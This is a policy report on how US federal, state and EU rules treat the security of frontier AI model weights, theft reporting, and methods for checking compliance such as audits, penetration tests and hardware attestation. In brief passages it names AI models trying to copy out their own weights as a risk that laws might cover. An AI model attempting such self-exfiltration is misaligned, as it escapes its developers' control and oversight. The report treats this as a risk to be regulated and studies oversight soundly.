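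In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued what would have been the first binding American rule on model weights, an export control in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. It also set security conditions for storing such weights overseas. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

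A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. The rule would have helped mainly by keeping legitimate copies of model weights out of poorly guarded foreign data centres.

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main federal instrument now in force. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not require developers to do anything about theft. The order mostly gives tasks to agencies. They must strengthen the government's own networks and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which could include someone who stole weights with an AI model's help.

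The order's arrangements for frontier models are voluntary. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets security conditions for this access, including safeguards against insiders, but none for the developer's own copy. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

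Agencies had until 1 August to design the review process. They went through a draft with several companies on 4 August, but the White House does not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing the technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy could let officials ask about a developer's defences without showing attackers which ones matter most. But the public can't find out whether officials ask about weight security, and a developer can decline to answer.

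### The June controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from the frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The directive was not a response to theft. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), the government later described its concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

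The department let a group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

HSF Kramer calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and links it to the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters. These letters tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product, and they take effect without a published rule. Commerce could presumably use one to stop a developer from storing weights in a certain country or letting foreign staff handle them. It might also demand better security as a condition of a licence.

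But the power is legally uncertain. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over its loss of access. Export controls are also an awkward way to make a developer secure a data centre in the United States, because they apply only when technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person.

The episode also affects how voluntary the June order is in practice. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still faced controls within days of its launch. HSF Kramer concludes that staying out of the review is a significant risk for a developer.

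### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Of the nine companies Grassley and Banks wrote to in April, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both. The text mentions cyber security as something a model might threaten, and includes a request that companies make sure their models don't break into other systems. That might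 cover a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The reported text doesn't mention a person stealing the weights, so an auditor could do everything the Accord requires without looking at how the company stores them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

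A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could be extended to weight security. Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

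### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the cyber security practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

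SB 53 does not specify any of those practices. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so its description of its security becomes an enforceable promise. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible, because a company that sets itself a lower standard is less likely to be penalised for missing it.

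New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, which adds mandatory audits.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state, international and voluntary frameworks for frontier AI and finds that nearly all require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. The frameworks differ more in what a developer has to achieve.

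### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring developers to protect their models as well as describe how they do it. Under Article 55(1)(d), the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, though providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

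The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million. In the earlier example, security measures cost such a developer $260 million more than they saved it. The threat of a fine would make them worth buying if the developer thought the chance of paying the maximum was at least

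$260 million ÷ $600 million ≈ 43%

This is a stronger incentive than RAND's hypothetical American regime with its 2% cap, which needed a 65% chance.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

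A company that signs that chapter sets a security goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. An appendix lists objectives for unreleased weights. The company should keep a register of every device and place that holds them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict access. It should also screen staff and have outsiders test its security. It may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives, and it may exempt a model weaker than one anybody can already download.

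Much of this resembles RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3, but the quality of the result depends on the company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR offers it only as an illustration and says it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### The main bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill puts developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations into three tiers:

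| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report incidents and publish a report on each new model at release |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

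The safety framework must cover cyber security for nonpublic weights, in wording close to California's. Unlike California's law, this one would have a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements were demanding, a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a vague promise.

Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum, the fines for a single violation would take 260 days to match the $260 million that the developer in the example saves by skipping the measures. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which a rich company would find harder to ignore than a fine.

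The secretary of commerce would also gain emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so officials might be able to use this power when a theft seemed likely. But they would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving the model. A theft by an intelligence service that wanted the model for spying would rarely meet that test.

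Large developers would also have to register with Commerce, and privately held ones would have to name everyone who owned 5% or more of the company. This would help officials notice foreign investors who might pressure the company, a risk that RAND addresses at SL4.

The bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

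If the bill passed, it would stop states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Losing those state rules would reduce protection unless a strict federal minimum made up for them.

### Other bills

Several other proposals touch on weights:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, and would make developers build the means to do so. Those means would not work on a stolen copy running elsewhere.
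- A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the subject of Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have developers hand their weights to the Energy Department on request. This would create another copy to guard.
- A House draft from June 2026 would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lawmakers would get an independent description of the problem, but developers would not have to fix anything.

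Senate Majority Leader John Thune has drafted with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz a bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International.

### What Anthropic has proposed

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

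Its security section is more detailed than the FRONTIER Act's. Developers would have to run a security programme that covers training systems and internal processes as well as the weights, and protects against outsiders and insiders. They would conduct regular penetration tests and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness the tests found and how far they had got in fixing them. Outside evaluators with access to versions of a model that lack safeguards would have to protect that access.

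In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill based on these ideas. The draft requires "a robust security program", according to a spokesperson quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. To halt a model, Commerce would have to show a federal judge in Washington that the model poses an imminent risk. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are like those in the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

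Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would let developers write, and relax, their own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). A developer could call its weight-security programme robust because it stopped criminals, and a judge would have no fixed standard for testing that claim. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws, which critics also attacked, and discuss changes to enforcement.

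Dario Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November that proposed five rules. The last is the most relevant to weights. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. If lawmakers counted weight protection as part of security, a developer would have to strengthen its defences before building a more powerful model.

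Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes a separate passage about China, in which he calls for "strong security to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets". Neither report mentions a specific level of security.

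Some lawmakers think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful to control.

### A regulator run with the industry

In July 2026 the administration considered a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, the AI version would also report to the SEC, and AI and financial companies would help set its standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a broadly similar plan that week, and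 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised it.

The idea resembles the industry certification that RAND studied, but could avoid its main weakness, which is that developers could stay out of the voluntary consortium. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. A compulsory body could set a security level for weights and update it faster than Congress can change a law. But the reported plan is about testing models before release, and a body focused on releases could neglect models that companies keep for themselves. The Accord that the administration chose in September created no such regulator.

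### Which rules would require protection against states

None of the rules in force expressly requires a developer to keep out a capable state.

| Rule or proposal | Attackers it names for weight security | Who chooses the level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | The companies |
| SB 53 | Internal and external parties | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Insiders, outsiders without state backing, others the company expects | The developer, subject to the EU's AI Office |
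| FRONTIER Act | None | Developers, above a minimum set by Commerce |
| Anthropic's framework | External and insider threats | The developer, with details to an agency on request |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring developers to defend against state attackers. Anthropic's framework describes weights as high-value targets for "sophisticated state actors", so the company could hardly tell the AI Office that it doesn't expect such attackers. OpenAI would also have difficulty saying so after months of public warnings about Chinese espionage. But the office would then have to decide what counts as an adequate defence, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The Act's wording would allow the office either to accept a plan for reaching security level 4 (SL4) over several years or to conclude that nobody can do better than SL3 for now.

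Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would decide how much security to require, and it could hold the largest developers to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). But another part of the bill might lower the standard, because it requires frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" practices. Background checks and encryption are widely accepted, but few companies use the isolated hardware that RAND recommends for defending against states.

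Anthropic's framework would scale security to "the consequences of compromise". For a model that could help build biological weapons, this seems to imply protection against any thief, including a state. However, the developer would judge those consequences for its own model, and would have a financial reason to be lenient.

### When a developer has to report a theft

Developers' duties to report a theft vary more than their duties to prevent one, and some laws don't count the theft itself as an incident.

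| Rule or proposal | Status | Does a theft that has injured nobody count? | Deadline after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Yes | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | 72 hours | Commerce Department |
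| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes, and so does a credible attempt | 7 days | Commerce Department |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Bill | If it is an acute national security risk | 72 hours | Pentagon |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Yes | 15 days | A government agency |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service without having to report the theft to California. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* mentions the deadline but not this limit. New York's original bill would have covered a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, but the amended law follows California's definitions closely.

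As a result, an American company that has signed the EU Code must tell EU officials within five days if someone steals the weights of a covered model, but no AI law requires it to tell the US government. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber attack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule could apply to a theft at Google, Meta or Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November. But it was written to inform shareholders, and it sets no deadline until the company decides that the theft is material.

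The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from US House Representative Nathaniel Moran, would do the most to fill this gap. It covers attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and attempts by a model to send out its own weights. The Commerce Department could pass reports to the intelligence agencies. It would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report about an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of any other report. A developer that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million a day.

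The bill also addresses one reason companies keep quiet, the fear that a report will be used against them. In general, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that developer. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to, reducing or preventing a risk to national security or public safety. Investigators who learned the same facts independently could also act on them. A developer might still hesitate to describe its weak defences in a report, because an agency could argue that demanding better ones would prevent a risk to national security.

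All of the deadlines run from when a developer discovers a theft or has good reason to believe one has happened, so shorter deadlines help only when the developer notices quickly. If it takes 60 days to notice, the government hears on day 63 under a 72-hour rule and on day 75 under a 15-day rule. If the developer notices on the first day, the government hears on day 4 or day 16, and those 12 days matter much more to other developers who may have the same intruder in their systems.

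### Models the rules can miss

The rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. California imposes the strongest duty now in force on such models. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but emergency planners are not well placed to judge whether a model would interest foreign spies.

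The EU learns about some models earlier, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. But the AI Act regulates models placed on the European market, so a model used only for a company's internal work can fall outside it. A developer that is automating its own research may not plan to sell its best model anywhere.

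The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department quarterly summaries like California's, and the largest developers' outside assessors would also examine internal use. Its register would list companies and their owners but not their models, and the detailed report on a model would be due only at release. Moran's bill would require a developer to report certain dangerous capabilities in a covered model within seven days, whether or not it had announced the model. Amodei would require a risk assessment before training or internal use, which would give the government the earliest notice if it received the assessment.

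Computing thresholds leave another gap. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier model as one that *was* trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Read literally, this excludes a model stolen after 0.9 × 10²⁶ calculations, even though the thief could finish training it. It also excludes a small model distilled from a developer's flagship, which might be nearly as useful for hacking and much easier to copy and run.

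A developer that finished a powerful model today and kept it for research could wait up to three months to send California a summary of the risks. Unless it had joined the voluntary federal review, it would not have to tell any federal agency that the model existed or where it stored the weights.

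## How compliance could be checked

California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both start with a developer's own description of its security. Someone then has to check that the description is true and that the defences are good enough. The weakest method is to take the developer's word, and the strongest is cryptographic proof of what software a chip is running. Stronger methods generally cost more and require the developer to reveal more.

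| Method | What the checker sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A signed statement or questionnaire | A little staff time |
| Review of a security plan | The developer's account of its risks and defences | Skilled people to write and judge the plan |
| Third-party audit | Records, settings and a sample of systems | Weeks or months of expert work |
| On-site inspection | Buildings, equipment and staff at work | Repeated visits or resident inspectors |
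| Penetration test | How the defences respond to an attack | Scarce specialists and some risk of disruption |
| Continuous monitoring | Automatic measurements from live systems | Engineering work and false alarms |
| Hardware proof | A signed record of the software on a chip | New equipment and less freedom to change things |

Most regulators combine several of these methods. In the American industries that Mitch and colleagues studied, overseers often used inexpensive reports and automated scans to decide where to send their few inspectors.

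### Declarations and security plans

A self-declaration makes the company answerable for false statements and requires someone there to go through the requirements before signing. But it can't reveal weaknesses that the company doesn't know about or prefers not to disclose.

Mitch and colleagues describe two cases where self-assessment went wrong. In the early years of the security rules for patient records, the US health department mostly let organisations assess themselves and rarely did formal audits. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors declare their own compliance with its cyber security rules. In 2019 auditors found contractors that had no second login check and that poorly handled known software flaws and protected sensitive government information. Many contractors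 now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

Some of those contractors may have believed what they signed. An honest company that is wrong about its defences fills in the form the same way as a dishonest one, so the reader can't tell them apart. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they blame on excessive self-certification and commercial pressure.

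A regulator can review a developer's security plan, which describes the developer's weaknesses, the attackers it expects and the reason for each defence. The regulator then decides whether the design would be adequate if the company built it. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the plan protects the main copy of the weights but doesn't mention backups. If the plan states a limit on outgoing data, the reviewer can also calculate how long a theft would take. But the plan doesn't show whether the defences are operating, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it if an engineer had switched the limit off.

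Writing a plan and judging it also take time and skilled staff. Small health providers struggled even to complete the required risk assessments. Frontier developers can afford the experts, so for them the main weakness of a plan is that it may not match their actual security.

### Third-party audits

To check whether the defences in the plan exist, an outside auditor reads access records, looks at system settings, interviews staff and tests a sample of systems. At SL3, the auditor could use RAND's 262 controls as a checklist. A good audit can show that the controls were working in the places and on the days the auditor checked.

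Samples can easily miss rare faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 accounts can reach a sensitive network and that ten of them lack the extra login check. An auditor who picks 50 accounts at random has a 5% chance of picking any particular one, so the chance of missing all ten faulty accounts is about

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The auditor would probably report that every account passed. An intruder needs only one of the ten.

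An auditor can also examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well, with login checks and abuse monitoring, while the systems that store its weights are much more exposed. An audit of the public service would then give a misleadingly favourable result. Developers also keep many versions of each model, including internal research versions and copies in customers' data centres, and the best-known version may be the best protected.

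Auditors' tools can fail as well. The payment card industry uses automated scanners to check that businesses have fixed known flaws. Mitch and colleagues cite independent tests in which some scanners did not reliably detect such flaws, so businesses with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

Because "audited" can mean many things, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels cover safety as well as security and are separate from RAND's security levels. Because they rate the audit rather than the company's security, an AAL-4 audit could find with great confidence that a company was badly protected.

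| Level | Duration | Access | Deliberate deception | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Unlikely to detect it | Possible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Internal records, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Unlikely to detect it | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Aims to address it | Not yet feasible |
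| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Designed to detect it | Not yet feasible |

An audit's findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should come with the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For instance, a finding that few people can copy the weights might lapse once more than 50 people can.

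### Inspections on site

Inspectors who visit a data centre can check things that records only describe. They can see whether an "isolated" network has a cable running out of the room, or whether guards stop people from bringing in phones. The regulator that Mitch and colleagues imagine for AI would send staff to interview engineers and executives, watch routine work such as a training run, and compare what they find with the company's written plan.

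An inspector sees little of what happens inside the software, and staff may behave better during a visit they know about. The health department makes some of its audits random and unannounced, partly because it can't visit every organisation regularly.

Yearly visits also leave long gaps. If a control fails at a random moment between visits, it stays broken for six months on average before an inspector returns. A thief with a one-megabit-per-second connection could copy a two-terabyte model in about that time.

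The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this by stationing at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. Gekker and colleagues suggest its programme as a model for AI. Assigning two inspectors to each of the nine companies that Grassley and Banks wrote to would take only 18 people, but the real number would be higher because developers use many data centres, some of which belong to cloud providers. The inspectors would also need to be vetted as strictly as the developer's own staff, since a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit them.

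### Penetration tests

Penetration testers try to reach an agreed target, such as a dummy file stored where the weights would be. They can combine small weaknesses that an auditor would examine separately. The test also shows how quickly the company's security team notices the intrusion and how it responds.

A successful test attack reveals a weakness the company can fix, but a failed one is harder to interpret because companies set the terms. Gekker and colleagues report that companies often give testers too little money or time, forbid important methods of attack, and don't require anyone to fix the faults found. The researchers want a standard that specifies the testers' resources and permissions. In tests that simulate the strongest attackers, the company would give testers an insider's credentials and detailed knowledge of the system, to make up for the years a state could spend preparing.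 The company might have to fix urgent faults within two weeks and other important ones within four, and the testers would then try again. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells such tests.

Even on generous terms, a commercial testing team can't match a leading intelligence service. According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some at OC4, often at a high price, but no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. Ten testers working for three months put in 30 person-months. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for two years puts in 24,000, or 800 times as much, and starts with tools and access the testers don't have. Government teams can narrow the gap, but they are also much smaller than an OC5 operation.

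### Why passing a test doesn't prove security

Suppose that testers make 20 independent attempts to reach the weights and all of them fail. The company might conclude that its defences are nearly perfect. To see how much the result really proves, let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that 20 attempts in a row fail is

(1 − p)²⁰

A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

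(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

So, at 95% confidence, each attempt could still have about a 14% chance of success. If it did, the chance that at least one of ten later attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.861¹⁰ ≈ 78%

The true chance may be far lower than 14%, but the test alone can't show that. Testers would have to fail 299 times in a row to bring the upper limit down to 1%. If each attempt took eight months, as one government test of a federal agency did, a single team would need about 200 years.

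The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 20 attempts were variations on five methods, the testers have only five independent results, and the upper limit rises to 45%. The calculation also assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers. A state that knows of a software flaw nobody else has found may succeed every time against a system the testers could not enter.

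Testers can also use evidence other than repeated attempts. If an auditor has confirmed that the only connection out of a building would take at least 20 years to carry the weights, this is good evidence against theft over the network, even if nobody has tried it 299 times. The most useful tests therefore check the assumptions behind a design, for instance by looking for a second connection.

### Continuous monitoring

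Between visits, software can check every day who has permission to read the weights, how much data is leaving, and whether all 1,000 accounts in the earlier example have the extra login check. It would find all ten that don't if the company had connected every account to the monitoring system.

Monitoring works well for measuring simple facts across many machines, but much less well for judging intent, because an employee stealing data may use the same permissions as one working late. An intruder who controls a computer may also be able to make it report that nothing is wrong.

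Gekker and colleagues expect that some tools could soon check access to weights and find badly configured equipment. Others, such as automatic checks on the behaviour of AI agents, may need years of research. Companies may also learn to improve their scores without improving their security. If a regulator judges them by the average time they take to detect an intrusion, they can lower that average by recording many trivial alarms that staff deal with in seconds.

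A regulator could check compliance from summaries, without seeing everything the monitors record. Mitch and colleagues imagine a regulator that would receive the results of regular scans and quarterly reports on attempted intrusions and response times. This is cheaper than a live feed and less dangerous if it leaks, but the regulator depends on the company to summarise its own data honestly.

### Proof from the hardware

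A checker who reads a log has to trust the computer that wrote it. Hardware attestation reduces the problem by having a protected part of the chip report what software is running. It typically works like this:

1. When the computer starts, the chip loads only software with an approved digital signature, a process called secure boot.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character.
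3. The checker sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key stored inside it.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code they have already examined.

If everything matches, the checker has strong evidence that this chip is running that program. An auditor can check the weights in the same way to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use. In confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip, customers can also check the program before they send it private information.

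A matching hash shows that the chip is running the approved program, but that program may have a flaw that lets someone copy the weights. The method also can't detect copies of the weights on other machines, and someone who extracts the secret key can forge the answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore requires hardware that at least shows signs of tampering if anybody disables secure boot.

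Current products depend on dozens of components, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Chip makers also lack a common format for the proof, so an auditor may need different tools for AMD and Nvidia chips. Most work so far has been on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material.

The tamper-resistant device that RAND wants for SL5 would have far fewer parts to trust, because it would only run the model. Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years away. They cite estimates from leading firms that protection against physical attack by a state will take 18 months to four years to develop. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

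### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All these methods look for weaknesses before an incident. An incident report shows where a defence failed, so a regulator can use it to check the earlier findings. If a developer loses data through an account that an auditor had approved, the regulator should question the auditor's other approvals.

Reports of near misses can help a regulator decide where to inspect. American nuclear regulators send more inspectors to sites that report repeated or serious problems. But the prospect of more inspections can also discourage companies from reporting. A developer with good detection may report 50 attempted intrusions while a careless one reports none, so a regulator that judged developers by the number of reports would punish the better company.

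Employees often know about problems that outsiders would not find. An engineer may have seen a colleague switch off a safeguard before a deadline, or a manager alter a filing to the regulator. Mitch and colleagues would let staff report problems to the regulator in confidence, ban retaliation, and allow these reports to trigger an audit or inspection. This costs little compared with employing permanent inspectors.

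A whistleblower can be mistaken or see only part of the system. Someone who takes documents home to prove a complaint may also create the kind of leak they are worried about. The regulator therefore needs a secure way to receive sensitive details, and staff need to know about it before they have something to report.

### Who pays the auditor and who is qualified

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapse showed the danger of auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI companies have only a few potential clients. If an auditor has four that pay equal fees, an unwelcome finding could cost it a quarter of its income.

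Stan reported that six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Each company can therefore look for an auditor whose approach suits it. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what it calls a giant loophole in the deal. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about who may do them.

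Other industries offer some remedies. After the Enron scandal, American law restricted auditors from selling consulting services to companies they audit and required the partner in charge to change periodically. It also created a public board to supervise auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire auditors, so a developer couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report.

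Auditors need skill as well as independence, but few people understand both AI systems and state-level attacks. Developers compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let a lead auditor bring in subcontractors for parts of the work. They think private firms should do most audits under government supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because this avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. For weight security, however, private auditors often lack the classified information they need to know which attacks to expect, so some would need security clearances.

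Nobody yet knows how reliable AI security audits are. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about the same company, and whether companies that do well in assessments have fewer security incidents. The second question will be hard to answer for thefts of frontier weights, because there are few developers and no confirmed cases.

### How findings stay secret

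A detailed audit report describes weaknesses in a developer's security that a thief could exploit. A firm that audits several developers holds several such reports, and a spy might find it easier to break into that firm than into any of its clients. The auditor therefore needs security as strong as that of the developers it examines, which a small firm may not be able to afford.

The simplest protection is to limit what auditors take away. An auditor checking how a company stores its weights, for example, does not need a copy of them. Auditors can read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and leave their notes there. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see some material, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI tools to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly.

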